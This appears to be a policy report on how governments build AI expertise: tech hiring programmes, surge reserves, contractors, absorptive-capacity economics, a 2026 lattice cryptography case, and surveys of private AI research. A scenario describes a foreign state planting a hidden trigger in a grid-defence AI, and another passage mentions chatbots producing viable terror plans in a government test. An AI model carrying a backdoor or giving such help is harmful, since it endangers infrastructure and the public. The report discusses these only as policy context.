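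The administration has put most of its effort into the US Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. The program received 6,000 applications in the first few months, but hiring was slow. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that 10 people had started work by May 2026, about 60 by June and about 500 by mid-November, against a goal of 1,000. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Another official said that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily put on leave after saying so.

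Tech Force has since added branches for particular agencies, including NASA Force and the Pentagon's War Force (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). OPM is also pushing agencies to recruit younger people in general, with a goal that at least 33% of hires from outside government be early-career workers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

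Hiring five hundred engineers in under a year is a respectable result for the federal government. Most of them will probably build and operate software, though, and an agency can't assume that a 24-year-old engineer will know how to challenge a company's safety case. The two-year term is a bigger concern than their age, since some recent graduates know current AI models better than senior officials do. An engineer who spends six months learning how an agency works has eighteen months left to use that knowledge before taking it elsewhere.

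Older fellowships have the same weakness. The US Digital Corps, which also recruits early-career technologists, graduated its largest class yet in July 2026. At the graduation, Kupor said that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). A House bill introduced that November would give such fellows a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). This is a good idea and would cost little, because the agency would already have seen the person work. Brookings also argues that short-term recruits need to work alongside permanent technologists who know the agency and retain what each group has learned.

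An expert on secondment works for the government temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government and the lending institution share the cost. The Act covers universities and many non-profit organisations but excludes companies. Agencies can appoint people from companies as temporary consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. As a result, the experts agencies can most easily borrow often have the least experience with unreleased frontier models.

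*Building AI Surge Capacity* looks at what the government would do if it needed many experts within days. In one of its scenarios, operators of the American power grid suspect that a foreign state has planted a hidden trigger in the AI system that defends the grid. If they leave the system on, it may be helping the attackers. If they switch it off, they lose their main means of detecting attacks. Somebody has to examine the model quickly, and the report divides the people who might be needed in such emergencies into eight categories:

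| Category | What its experts do |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand and control AI systems |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test models and attack them to find weaknesses |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several AI systems interact, including collusion |
| Engineering and hardware | Modify models, monitor computing power, and roll systems back or shut them down |
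| Adversarial defence | Protect model weights and remove hidden triggers |
| Application security | Stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive training data |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Compare a model's security controls with official standards |

The institute looked for these people through interviews and public information. It found small groups inside government, at CAISI (now CAISSI), the Energy Department's national laboratories, the defence research agency DARPA and the intelligence agencies. Most of the experts were outside government. AI companies employ the largest number and cover nearly every category, but are the hardest to recruit from. Universities are strong on theory, and non-profit groups work on problems that companies neglect. The easiest to call on are probably federally funded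 research centres such as MITRE and RAND, which are private organisations that work mainly for the government and already employ many people with clearances.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of experts who, much like military reservists, would obtain clearances in advance, train together and have their regular jobs protected when called up. The June 2026 memorandum adopts part of this idea by giving OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of outside AI experts, but OPM could do that without enrolling anyone. ARI adds that the reserve has no dedicated funding or statutory basis, so a later president could easily drop it.

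A reserve would suit rare emergencies better than the steady work of reviewing new models. It would also be hard to staff when a crisis involved a company's model. The people who knew the model best would work for that company, which would need them itself, and a reservist from a competitor would get a close look at a rival's technology.

One advantage of reserves and short tours over permanent teams is that the government can move people as responsibilities change. Horizon points out that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy in late 2025. A staffing plan written that year would not have put AI experts there, but by June 2026 the Treasury was leading a new programme that uses AI to find and fix software flaws.

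### Advice for legislators

Legislators need technical staff to advise them more than to test AI systems. They vote on what agencies may demand from AI companies and question the agencies afterwards, so they need someone who can tell them when an answer is evasive. A member of the US House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, who together cover issues ranging from farm subsidies to foreign wars.

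Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies on its behalf, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. OTA published about 750 studies. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it, which saved roughly $22 million a year. Critics said that other bodies could do the same work and that OTA's studies, which often took more than a year, came too late for the votes they were supposed to inform. Slowness would be a more serious problem for AI than it was for most technologies of the 1980s. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

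No single body took over. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings, such as the one on the June 2026 testing scheme, but it mostly synthesises what others have published. GAO began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. It can now run tests of its own, which gives Congress a little testing capacity that doesn't depend on the president's agencies. According to a 2026 FedScoop headline, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced viable terror plans in a GAO test.

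Members of Congress also get technical help from fellows. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and Horizon runs fellowships in Congress and the agencies. A good fellow can explain a bill's technical flaws the same afternoon, which the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could not do. But fellows usually leave after a year or two. Private donors also pay for many of these posts, so an office's only AI expert may have come through an organisation with its own views on AI policy. Members get the rest of their advice from hearings, academics and lobbyists, and AI companies can afford far more lobbyists than anyone else in the debate.

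Britain's Parliament has kept a permanent body, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which dates from 1989 and writes short briefings for both Houses. Legislators often have time only for a short briefing, but briefings can't replace the long studies that OTA produced. A legislature that wants such studies has to pay for them before it knows which votes they will affect.

### Renting expertise from contractors

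A government that struggles to hire experts could pay a company to supply them. Contractors can start work quickly when a contract already exists, the conflict-of-interest rules for employees don't apply to them in the same way, and a ministry can stop paying for them when it no longer needs them. *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends standby contracts for these reasons.

Agencies already rely on contractors for much of their own AI. Of the 2025 uses for which agencies gave details, contractors had developed about 63%, alone or with government staff. The share was 72% among fully deployed systems, while systems still in development were split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building AI and so developing more of it themselves, or that they may be able to make prototypes but need outside help to deploy them. Another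 round of inventories could help distinguish between these explanations if agencies fill them in properly. In 2025, agencies didn't report who developed the system in more than half of the entries.

HealthCare.gov had nothing to do with AI, but it shows the risk of a government managing a technical project without enough technical staff. The US government paid dozens of contractors to build the website, where people could buy health insurance, and opened it in October 2013. Six people managed to enrol on the first day. The agency in charge had taken on the job of making the parts work together, but it lacked the staff to see how badly that was going. A small team of engineers, several of them from technology companies, got the site working in about two months. The government founded the US Digital Service the following year so that it would have such engineers before another project failed.

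Everyone could see that HealthCare.gov didn't work, but a bad evaluation of an AI model looks much like a good one. Suppose a ministry pays a contractor to test whether a new model can break into a power company's network, and the contractor reports that it failed in all 50 attempts. The model may be unable to do it. Or the contractor may have stopped each attempt after ten minutes to save money, or copied the network so badly that nobody could have broken in. An official who can't tell these explanations apart can't judge what the result means, and will probably pass it on to the minister anyway.

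A ministry that relies on a contractor to test AI models, without technical staff of its own, can't specify the right test or judge whether the price is reasonable. It also can't easily change suppliers if only the current one understands how the tests work, and it loses access to that knowledge when the contract ends. The contractor may also hope to sell its services to the AI company whose model it is testing.

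A government can contract out most of this work, but it must have good reviewers on its own staff before it signs the contract. Two or three could ask the contractor for complete records of the attempts, repeat a few with better tools, and refuse to pay for a test that was too easy to pass.

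## How funding and doing research helps agencies understand private AI

A reviewer who could spot a weak test of an AI model in 2024 may miss one today, because the models and the ways of testing them have changed. Agencies can pay for courses and briefings, but economists who study companies have found that an organisation can also keep up with a field by doing some of the research itself.

### Absorptive capacity

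Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that doing research teaches people to understand what others discover, as well as producing new knowledge. Economists had thought of research as producing only new knowledge, which other companies could use for free once it became public. Cohen and Levinthal called the ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere "absorptive capacity". A company's own chemists, for example, can notice a competitor's patent that the company might otherwise miss, and see which step matters. This helps explain why companies pay for basic research that their rivals can also read.

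Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates their model, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$z = M + \gamma\,(\theta R + T)$$

Here $z$ is the knowledge an organisation gains in a given period, $M$ is its own research, and $R$ is research by the rest of the industry. The spillover rate, $\theta$, is the share of $R$ that outsiders can access. $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities. Absorptive capacity, $\gamma$, is the share of this available knowledge that the organisation uses. Both $\gamma$ and $\theta$ lie between 0 and 1.

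Suppose an agency does 3 units of AI research and private companies do 100, half of which becomes public (a spillover rate of 0.5). Ignoring university research, an agency with an absorptive capacity of 0.1 gains 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 8 units of knowledge, and one with an absorptive capacity of 0.4 gains 23. If the companies then publish less and the spillover rate falls to 0.1, the second agency gains only 7 units, less than the first gained before the change.

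| Absorptive capacity | Half of private research is public | A tenth of private research is public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 7 |

Better staff add 15 units when companies are open and only 3 when they are secretive. More openness adds 16 units for the strong agency and 4 for the weak one. So research and access to company information complement each other, and a government that invests in only one will gain little.

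The example departs slightly from the model by giving the two agencies different absorptive capacities for the same amount of research. In the model, absorptive capacity rises with an organisation's own research, at a diminishing rate. Dreyfus uses the formula $\gamma = 1 - e^{-M/d}$, where $d$ measures how difficult the subject is. If 3 units of research give an absorptive capacity of 0.1, then $d$ is about 28.5, and doubling the research to 6 units raises absorptive capacity to 0.19. If companies are open, the agency's total knowledge then rises from 8 to 15.5 units. The 3 extra units of research therefore add 7.5 units of knowledge, 4.5 of which come from understanding other people's work better.

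To reach 0.4 just by doing more research, the agency would need about 14.5 units, nearly five times what it started with. An agency that can't afford this has to choose research closer to what the companies do. Staff who spend a year trying to make language models misbehave will understand a company's safety report better than staff who spend it using AI to classify satellite images, even if the two projects cost the same.

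Dreyfus also assumes that companies have to look for public knowledge, by reading product literature, going to trade meetings or taking a rival's product apart, rather than receiving it automatically. An organisation that never looks gets nothing from its absorptive capacity. This seems true of agencies too, since a government scientist with no time to read what AI companies publish doesn't benefit from being able to understand it.

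#### The evidence, and whether it applies to agencies

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers. They couldn't observe learning directly, so they checked the theory's prediction that companies do more of their own research where outside knowledge is harder to use. The data mostly supported this. Company research increased more with relevant knowledge from basic sciences such as physics than with relevant knowledge from applied sciences, which companies can use more easily.

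Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, list later studies that support the idea, including one of the pharmaceutical industry and one of industries in thirteen countries. They consider a study of exporters perhaps the most persuasive. It used separate data to identify innovative companies and to measure spillovers, and found that the innovators' exports responded more to other companies' research.

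Statistical tests usually find that a company benefits more from its rivals' research if it does a lot itself. *R&D/Returns Causality* points out that this is puzzling, because a company that does half of its industry's research shouldn't have much to learn from rivals that do 5% each. The correlation may instead reflect innate ability, since capable companies might both do more research and profit more from it. The puzzle about large companies doesn't arise for governments, which do little of the research and have plenty to learn, but the doubt about cause and effect still applies. An agency with a good research programme may understand AI because it is good at hiring, in which case a research budget won't do much for a badly run agency.

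None of these studies is about government agencies, so applying the theory to them extends it. Aghion and Jaravel similarly extend it to countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, and conclude that those with little absorptive capacity can't use new knowledge from the leaders and fall further behind. But countries, like companies, use the knowledge to produce more, while an agency mainly needs it to judge what others have produced. That takes less knowledge in some ways, because testers don't need to know how to train a model to show that it can break into a network, but more in others, because the agency has to consider misuse that the developer has no commercial reason to study.

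Companies also learn fairly quickly from their sales whether they have understood a technology, while an agency can misunderstand AI for years before anything corrects it. Giving up research in a fast-moving field is therefore riskier for an agency than for a company. Without researchers, the agency may not recognise the developments that would persuade it to resume, and the longer it waits, the more it has to catch up on.

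The model leaves out one advantage governments have, the ability to raise the spillover rate by requiring companies to disclose more. Dreyfus treats that rate as something a company cannot change.

### Government research compared with grants and patents

*Government Research*, a 2025 Yale Law Journal article by Traficonte, argues that doing research builds a government's abilities more than paying others to do it. Research by the government's own scientists and laboratories, called intramural research, has recently taken up about 45% of the federal research budget, but legal scholars who compare ways of encouraging innovation have mostly ignored it.

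Traficonte compares what officials need to know to run patents, grants and government laboratories. Patent examiners check whether an invention meets the legal tests, and don't have to judge whether it is useful to society. Officials who award grants need more knowledge, because they organise the reviews and sometimes set priorities. But most grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, go to projects that the researchers proposed themselves, and the agency deliberately relies on the scientific community's judgement. A government laboratory, by contrast, has to employ people who are good enough to do the research, and those people then work close to the officials who make policy.

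Traficonte's opening example is the Moderna vaccine against COVID-19. In January 2020 a team of civil servants at an NIH laboratory received the genetic sequence of the new virus and quickly identified the protein that a vaccine should target. The team had worked on earlier coronaviruses and had a longstanding collaboration with Moderna, which supplied the technology to deliver the vaccine. Traficonte doesn't use the term "absorptive capacity", but this is a good illustration of it, because people in government knew enough to see what to do with a promising private technology. Francis Collins, a former NIH director, told Traficonte that a team like this would be "difficult to fund" with grants.

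The equation gives some support to this argument. If an agency spends its 3 units on university grants instead of its own research, it gains only a fraction of the resulting knowledge rather than all of it. With an absorptive capacity of 0.1, it ends up with 0.1 × (50 + 3) = 5.3 units instead of 8. This assumes that the agency keeps the same absorptive capacity after it stops doing research. By Dreyfus's formula, an agency with no research of its own would learn nothing, but this is an underestimate because grant officials learn something from reading proposals.

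Traficonte relies mainly on reasoning about institutions and on case studies of two research organisations, the NIH's own programme and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Nobody measured whether their officials understood private research better than officials who only award grants. Traficonte names AI as the most important field in which private interests now decide how a technology develops, and suggests that government research could be a counterweight. But while the government has been a leader in vaccines and nuclear physics for decades, a government AI laboratory would start far behind the companies. Its scientists might need several years before they could do for AI what the NIH team did for vaccines.

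Traficonte focuses mostly on governments that want to steer technology, which is more ambitious than following it. An agency that only wants to know what companies are doing needs less from its laboratories, so it could benefit from much smaller laboratories.

Intramural research has drawbacks that grants partly avoid. Politicians can redirect a government laboratory more easily than a few hundred universities, and its scientists may feel pressure to report what the agency wants to hear. A new administration can also close a programme just as people start to learn from it. Traficonte counts the Trump administration's cuts as an example, and argues for better safeguards rather than less government research. But many university scientists can profit from the inventions they would be advising on, and an AI professor who consults for an AI company isn't obviously more independent than a civil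 servant.

### What officials learn from different research programmes

The programmes that governments use for AI research differ in how much they teach about the capability trajectory of private AI.

Scientists in government laboratories can change a model whose weights are public and test the effects. They learn how much a score depends on the wording of a question or the tools the model has, which a reviewer needs to know when a company reports a reassuring result. If they run the same experiment on every new model, they can also track a trend, though it will lag behind what companies use internally because it covers only the models they can obtain. How much they learn about private AI also depends heavily on what they study. For example, the Energy Department's laboratories use AI to model the climate, but this probably teaches them very little about whether next year's language models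 will be able to hack a power company.

Some government research that has nothing to do with language models is still closely relevant to questions about private AI. The Idaho National Laboratory, for example, has a full-scale power grid for security experiments. Its staff already know how an attack on a grid works, so an official with a question about AI and a power company's security could use their help. They might learn to operate an AI agent in a week or two, but an AI specialist couldn't learn as much about power grids in that time.

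Grant programme managers see ideas early, because researchers propose work a year or more before they publish the results. A manager who reads two hundred proposals can tell which methods researchers have started to take seriously and which they have given up on. Managers could learn more about private AI this way when universities and companies worked on similar problems. Few universities can now afford to train anything like a frontier model, so managers learn more from their proposals about how to study such models than about what companies will build next.

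Managers at DARPA, the US defence research agency, play a more active part. They define a problem and pay several teams to work on it, which lets them compare approaches. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in software, with help from leading AI companies. The systems found a much larger share of the planted flaws in the final than in the semi-final a year earlier. The tasks had changed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the managers saw a dangerous ability improve and could ask the teams why. DARPA managers usually leave after three to five years, taking much of what they have learned with them.

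**Shared computing** programmes give researchers access to chips that they couldn't otherwise afford. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, began a pilot programme, and companies donated some of the computing time and models. The officials who run such a programme learn what experiments cost and how much computing power people ask for. This helps them judge whether a company's account of a training run is plausible, but they learn little about what the resulting model can do. The programme helps the agency mainly indirectly, by allowing more outsiders to check companies' claims. In the equation, shared computing raises $T$, but the agency still needs absorptive capacity to make use of it.

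**National-laboratory projects with AI companies** are the only channel here that gives government scientists regular contact with the people who build frontier models. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories. These scientists can test a model on secret problems that the company could not set itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, has also worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. Each side presumably learned something from the other, since the government knew which questions were dangerous and the company knew how to build the filter.

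These projects raise both the spillover rate and absorptive capacity, but the company decides which model to supply and usually which projects to join. A laboratory that depends on the model for its own work will be reluctant to annoy the supplier, and confidentiality terms may prevent its scientists from telling another agency what they have seen. The scientists also learn only about the model they are given, which may not be the company's best. They could track progress better if they kept a fixed set of secret problems and tried every new model on them. Companies couldn't train on these problems, and testing each model would take little work once the problems existed.

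### The lattice cryptography results of November 2026

A recent case shows how research experience can help an agency respond to private AI work. Today's most common encryption will fail if someone builds a large enough quantum computer, so NIST, the US standards agency, has published "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their designers used lattices with a lot of algebraic structure to make the standards efficient, but an attacker could try to exploit that structure.

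On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several results about lattices. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice-based encryption. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the findings did not threaten current systems, but an official who saw only the headline might have worried. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also told organisations to speed up their move to the new standards.

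NIST's cryptographers were well prepared for the question. The agency started a public contest for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, after outside researchers had spent years trying to break the candidates, sometimes successfully. It still had a team working on the subject a year before Anthropic's announcement. *Considerations for Achieving Cryptographic Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on replacing one cryptographic algorithm with another, and seven of its eleven authors worked at NIST.

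The details of the attack also favoured people who knew the standards well. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an outside panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains that the attack is fast only in a particular sense. For a fixed number $k$ of lattice components, each of size $n$, its running time grows roughly as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

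which is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected as $n$ increases. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and get their extra security from a larger $k$, which the attack handles badly. Even for the smallest versions of the standards, the panel estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains somewhere around $2^{266}$ atoms. Someone who had helped to write the standards would have known to ask about $n$ and $k$ on the first day.

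This doesn't prove that in-house expertise made NIST fast. Anthropic gave the results to several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them, and the panel released its assessment on the same day as the results. NIST responded three days later, so it could simply have read the assessment and agreed. It could also consult the National Security Agency, which had recently published a report on cryptographic security. Three days wasn't exceptionally fast, either. On 1 December, the security company Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), which also explained that the new algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

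An agency with no cryptographers could have repeated the panel's correct conclusions, but it would have had no good way to check them and would struggle with the decisions that follow. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack in the near future, and it urges NIST to prioritize standards based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST now has to decide how much efficiency to give up for protection against an attack that doesn't yet exist, and how quickly. The panel can advise, but NIST sets the standards and is accountable for them.

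So the panel probably explains much of the speed, and NIST's own expertise matters more for the decisions that follow. But staff losses put that expertise at risk. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency's recent progress on encryption came "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that its queue of work would otherwise be in much better shape.

The panel also contributed some absorptive capacity of a new kind. Its members used AI models to make Anthropic's attack cheaper and to estimate its cost. An agency's staff might use AI in the same way on results that would once have taken them months to understand, as long as they can tell when the AI is wrong.

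The case is less encouraging about agencies' ability to follow AI itself. NIST could assess the results without knowing anything about the model that found them, because the validity of a mathematical result doesn't depend on who proved it. To judge the model's abilities, officials would need to know how many other systems it had attacked, how often it had failed and how much computing power it had used. A model that finds one attack after a year of trying on fifty systems is much less alarming than one that finds it in an afternoon. Only the company has this information, and NIST can't get it from its decades of work on cryptography.

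Anthropic did report some failures, saying it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. CIRG treats this, together with other results in the papers, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attacks, so the panel asks AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems withstood them and how much effort went into each. If companies agreed, agencies would learn about both the security of encryption and the progress of AI from the same document.

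### Whether a small research programme can teach enough

Governments do very little AI research compared with companies. According to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In 2021, a national commission had recommended $16 billion of public money for 2025, about a seventh of the 2024 private figure.

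The two figures measure different things. Investment figures usually count the money that investors put into AI companies, which pays for buildings, sales staff and chips that serve customers as well as research. But they tend to leave out research that large companies such as Google fund from their own revenue. The public figure excludes defence, and the two figures cover different years. The ratio of 33 to 1 is therefore only a rough indication of scale, and it is probably higher now because private spending has been growing quickly.

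Cohen and Levinthal's equation makes this growth look harmless. An agency with an absorptive capacity of 0.1 takes in a tenth of the available knowledge whether companies do 100 units of research or 10,000. Leahy and Neary call this feature of the model unsatisfactory, and they discuss an alternative by the economists Kamien and Zang in which the usable part of others' research is

$$y = (1-\delta)\,M^{\delta} R^{1-\delta}$$

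where $\delta$ is the difficulty of absorbing it. Take $\delta = 0.5$, with 3 units of public research and 100 of private research. The agency can use 8.7 units, or nearly 9% of what the companies do. If private research grows to 400 units and the agency's stays the same, it can use 17.3 units, which is only about 4%. The agency knows twice as much as before and yet understands half as large a share of what is going on. To keep its share constant, it would have to quadruple its own research too.

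Neither formula is enough to determine whether 4% is sufficient, because both weight all knowledge equally. An agency that worries mainly about hacking could learn a great deal about it and ignore advances in video generation. It would do badly if the next danger came from an area it had ignored.

CSIS responds to the comparison of budgets by arguing that public and private research are complements, with public money paying for early ideas that companies later turn into products. This is a good argument for public funding as a way to get more innovation, but officials don't necessarily understand the innovations they fund. American agencies funded AI from the 1950s onwards, including early chatbots and programs for medical diagnosis, and helped to develop the neural networks behind today's models, yet companies' progress still surprised governments. A larger grant budget could even widen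 the gap between what companies and agencies understand, if companies absorbed the results faster.

A government that wants to understand AI should look at what its own staff learn from its research, because the total budget is a poor guide to that. CSIS mentions interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, as a subject that companies have too little incentive to fund. It would suit a small government group well. The researchers could work on models with public weights and would learn to judge a company's claim that it had looked inside a model and found nothing wrong.

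Agencies will not learn from any affordable amount of public research what it is like to train a model on a hundred thousand chips, or what problems appear only in the largest models. They have to learn this from the companies or from people who used to work there.

Fifty researchers at $2 million each, including salaries and computing, would cost $100 million a year, or about 3% of the $3.3 billion. How much the government learned from them would depend on how they spent their time. They should probably spend a few weeks each year reviewing AI companies' safety reports, because even an excellent researcher who has never read one won't know what companies tend to leave out.

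## Measuring the scale of private AI research

Investment totals like the one CSIS uses are a poor measure of how much AI research companies do. Companies leave better records of this research when they ask the government to pay for part of it, when they answer official surveys, and when they buy chips, buildings and electricity.

### Research that the US defence department reimburses

The US defence department already has a system in which companies report research that they chose themselves. The research goes by the name of independent research and development (IRAD), and GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020) puts the department's payments for it at about $4–5 billion a year. The system works like this:

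1. A defence contractor picks a project. The department doesn't specify it, but it is often the contractor's main customer, so contractors tend to work on things that it might buy.
2. A major contractor enters the project in a database at the Defense Technical Information Center, and updates the entry every year and when the project ends. "Major" means that the company charged more than $11 million of such costs to defence contracts in the previous year.
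3. The contractor adds the cost to its overheads, along with its legal and accounting costs, and negotiates the overhead rate with department officials.
4. Each defence contract carries some of these overheads, so the department pays for part of the research.
5. Auditors check a selection of the costs. If a major contractor left a project out of the database, they disallow its cost.

A contractor that spends $50 million on its own AI project and does 60% of its business with the department might recover around $30 million, and the department would receive a description of the whole project. Under an ordinary research contract, the government learns only about the work it ordered. Officials could also use independent research and development (IRAD) to learn what companies expect to matter in five years.

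GAO found that the department still did not know how the projects fitted its technology goals. It read four recent science strategies from the department and the armed services and saw no sign that the planners had considered IRAD. Army and navy research officials acknowledged that they didn't review the projects to see how they fitted those goals. GAO itself compared all 2,242 projects that contractors completed in fiscal year 2018 with the department's ten priorities, and found that 38% matched one.

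The database would not have helped the planners much. GAO looked at more than 440 entries and found that many gave the project's estimated cost as $1. Contractors didn't have to report the final cost or say whether a project was basic research or product development. GAO wanted to know how many projects aimed at a breakthrough and how many at a small improvement, but 19% of the entries in its sample had too little information to tell. The database was especially poor for AI. Contractors could link a project to one of the technical fields that several armed services share, but AI had no field of its own, even though it was one of the ten priorities.

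Some of this vagueness was deliberate. *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Independent Research and Development Technical Descriptions* (Federal Register, 2012) introduced the reporting duty. In it, the department said it needed only an unclassified overview of about two pages, and that companies would control how specific it was. Contractors had objected that rivals might see their trade secrets. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Ressler (2015) note in *Independent Research and Development (IR&D)* that companies are reluctant to put sensitive information in writing at all.

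Gansler and colleagues also describe how the policy has alternated between control and freedom since the Second World War. By the 1980s reporting had become a burden for contractors and for the officials who evaluated the reports, so in the 1990s the department cut back its technical exchanges with industry. The 2012 rule reversed some of this. From 2016 contractors also had to discuss each project with a suitable official before starting it. The department probably learned more from these discussions than it could from a two-page summary, but companies complained about the burden and the department dropped the requirement in 2018.

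A bigger problem was that hardly anyone had the job of reading the reports. The department's 1999 instructions told officials to review summaries of contractors' research and consider them in planning. The 2014 version left this out. A senior official disagreed that the department had dropped the requirement, and argued that the database gave the department a wider view because submissions had risen from under 1,000 a year to between 5,000 and 7,000. But one analyst reading 25 summaries a day could get through 6,000 in 240 working days, roughly a year's submissions.

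The Department of Defense put more effort into auditing contractors' independent research and development (IRAD) costs than into using information about the research for planning. Between October 2014 and February 2020, officials questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in projected IRAD costs and removed $202 million. Contractors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) they doubted that the department would use more information for planning and not just for audits, which seems reasonable given this record.

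The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to consider collecting more information and to review the projects every year. The follow-up record for GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* shows that the department acted fairly quickly on the first. In June 2021 a senior official endorsed new database fields for a project's cost, its type and the priority it served. The annual review needed a revised instruction, which the department promised for June 2022 and then for December 2023. GAO lists that recommendation as open, with the last update in July 2023.

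### Reporting terms for AI grants, contracts and computing time

A government could similarly require any AI company that accepts a grant, a contract or time on a public supercomputer to report each year on all its large training runs, including those it funded itself. The reports could resemble those Mulani and Whittlestone proposed, but companies would have a financial reason to write them. The IRAD experience suggests asking for a few numbers that auditors can check, such as the chips and computing time each run used, and naming the officials who will read the reports.

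Such terms would be much weaker for AI than for weapons, because AI companies depend less on public money. According to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, the federal government paid for $32 billion, or about 4%, of the $722 billion of research and development (R&D) that American businesses did in 2023. EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026) gives the share in 2011 as about 11%.

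Most of the federal money also goes to other kinds of companies. Aerospace and two other industry groups received 81% of it, which left about $6 billion for all other industries. NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that the information industry, which includes software publishers, did $195 billion of R&D that year. Even if the entire $6 billion had gone to the information industry, it would have paid for only 3% of that industry's R&D.

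This source of influence is probably shrinking in other countries too. *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reports that government R&D budgets across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell 2.7% after inflation in 2025, while spending by the largest corporate investors accelerated.

In July 2025 the US defence department awarded four leading AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is a lot of money for most suppliers, but a company that expects to spend $1 billion on one training run could turn down such a contract to keep its plans secret. AI companies also tend to sell the government the same products they sell everyone else, at a fixed price, so they don't claim research overheads that the department could threaten to disallow.

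The companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. Universities and small firms would sign because they need the grants and computing time, so the government would have good records on the developers it worries about least. If it then made the terms stricter, it might also lose suppliers whose models it wants to use.

Governments have more influence when they control something a company can't easily buy elsewhere. A developer that wants public land for a data centre, or a quick connection to the grid, may accept reporting terms it would reject for a research grant. The government would have to settle the terms before construction, while it could still refuse the land or the connection.

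### The official survey of business research

NCSES, the US government's office for science statistics, and the Census Bureau survey business R&D every year. Companies must answer, and the Census Bureau keeps their answers confidential. For 2023, the survey covered 46,000 companies, chosen to represent about 1.16 million, and included all those known to do a lot of research. One coordinator in each company receives the questionnaire and passes its sections to accountants, research managers and personnel staff. The questions include how much of the company's R&D was in particular technologies, including AI.

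About 71% of the companies responded for 2023, but they accounted for an estimated 94% of the research by companies with a known research record. To make up for missing responses, NCSES gives more weight to similar companies that did respond, or uses published accounts.

The survey produced these estimates of AI R&D by American businesses:

- $29 billion in 2021, from NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, which came out in December 2024;
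- $37 billion in 2022, from NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*;
- $65 billion in 2023, from *Science and Engineering Indicators*.

NCSES scheduled its next release for 29 October 2026. SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a series on American innovation, puts the new total for all business R&D in 2024 at $765 billion but gives no figure for AI.

AI spending grew by 28% in 2022 and 76% in 2023. A jump is plausible because ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, but officials shouldn't rely on its exact size. For 2023, some companies removed spending that didn't meet the definition of R&D, and NCSES warns that this lowered the total compared with earlier years. If AI developers were among those companies, the true jump was larger. But some companies may have started to describe ordinary software work as AI once AI became fashionable, which would have exaggerated the jump.

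The survey also counts all kinds of AI together. Manufacturers did 26% of the AI R&D in 2023, and a carmaker's work on automatic braking can count as much as work on a frontier model. Officials who worry about frontier models would want a separate figure for them, but NCSES might be unable to publish one. It withholds numbers that would reveal an individual company's operations, and so few companies train frontier models that even their combined total could reveal what one of them is doing.

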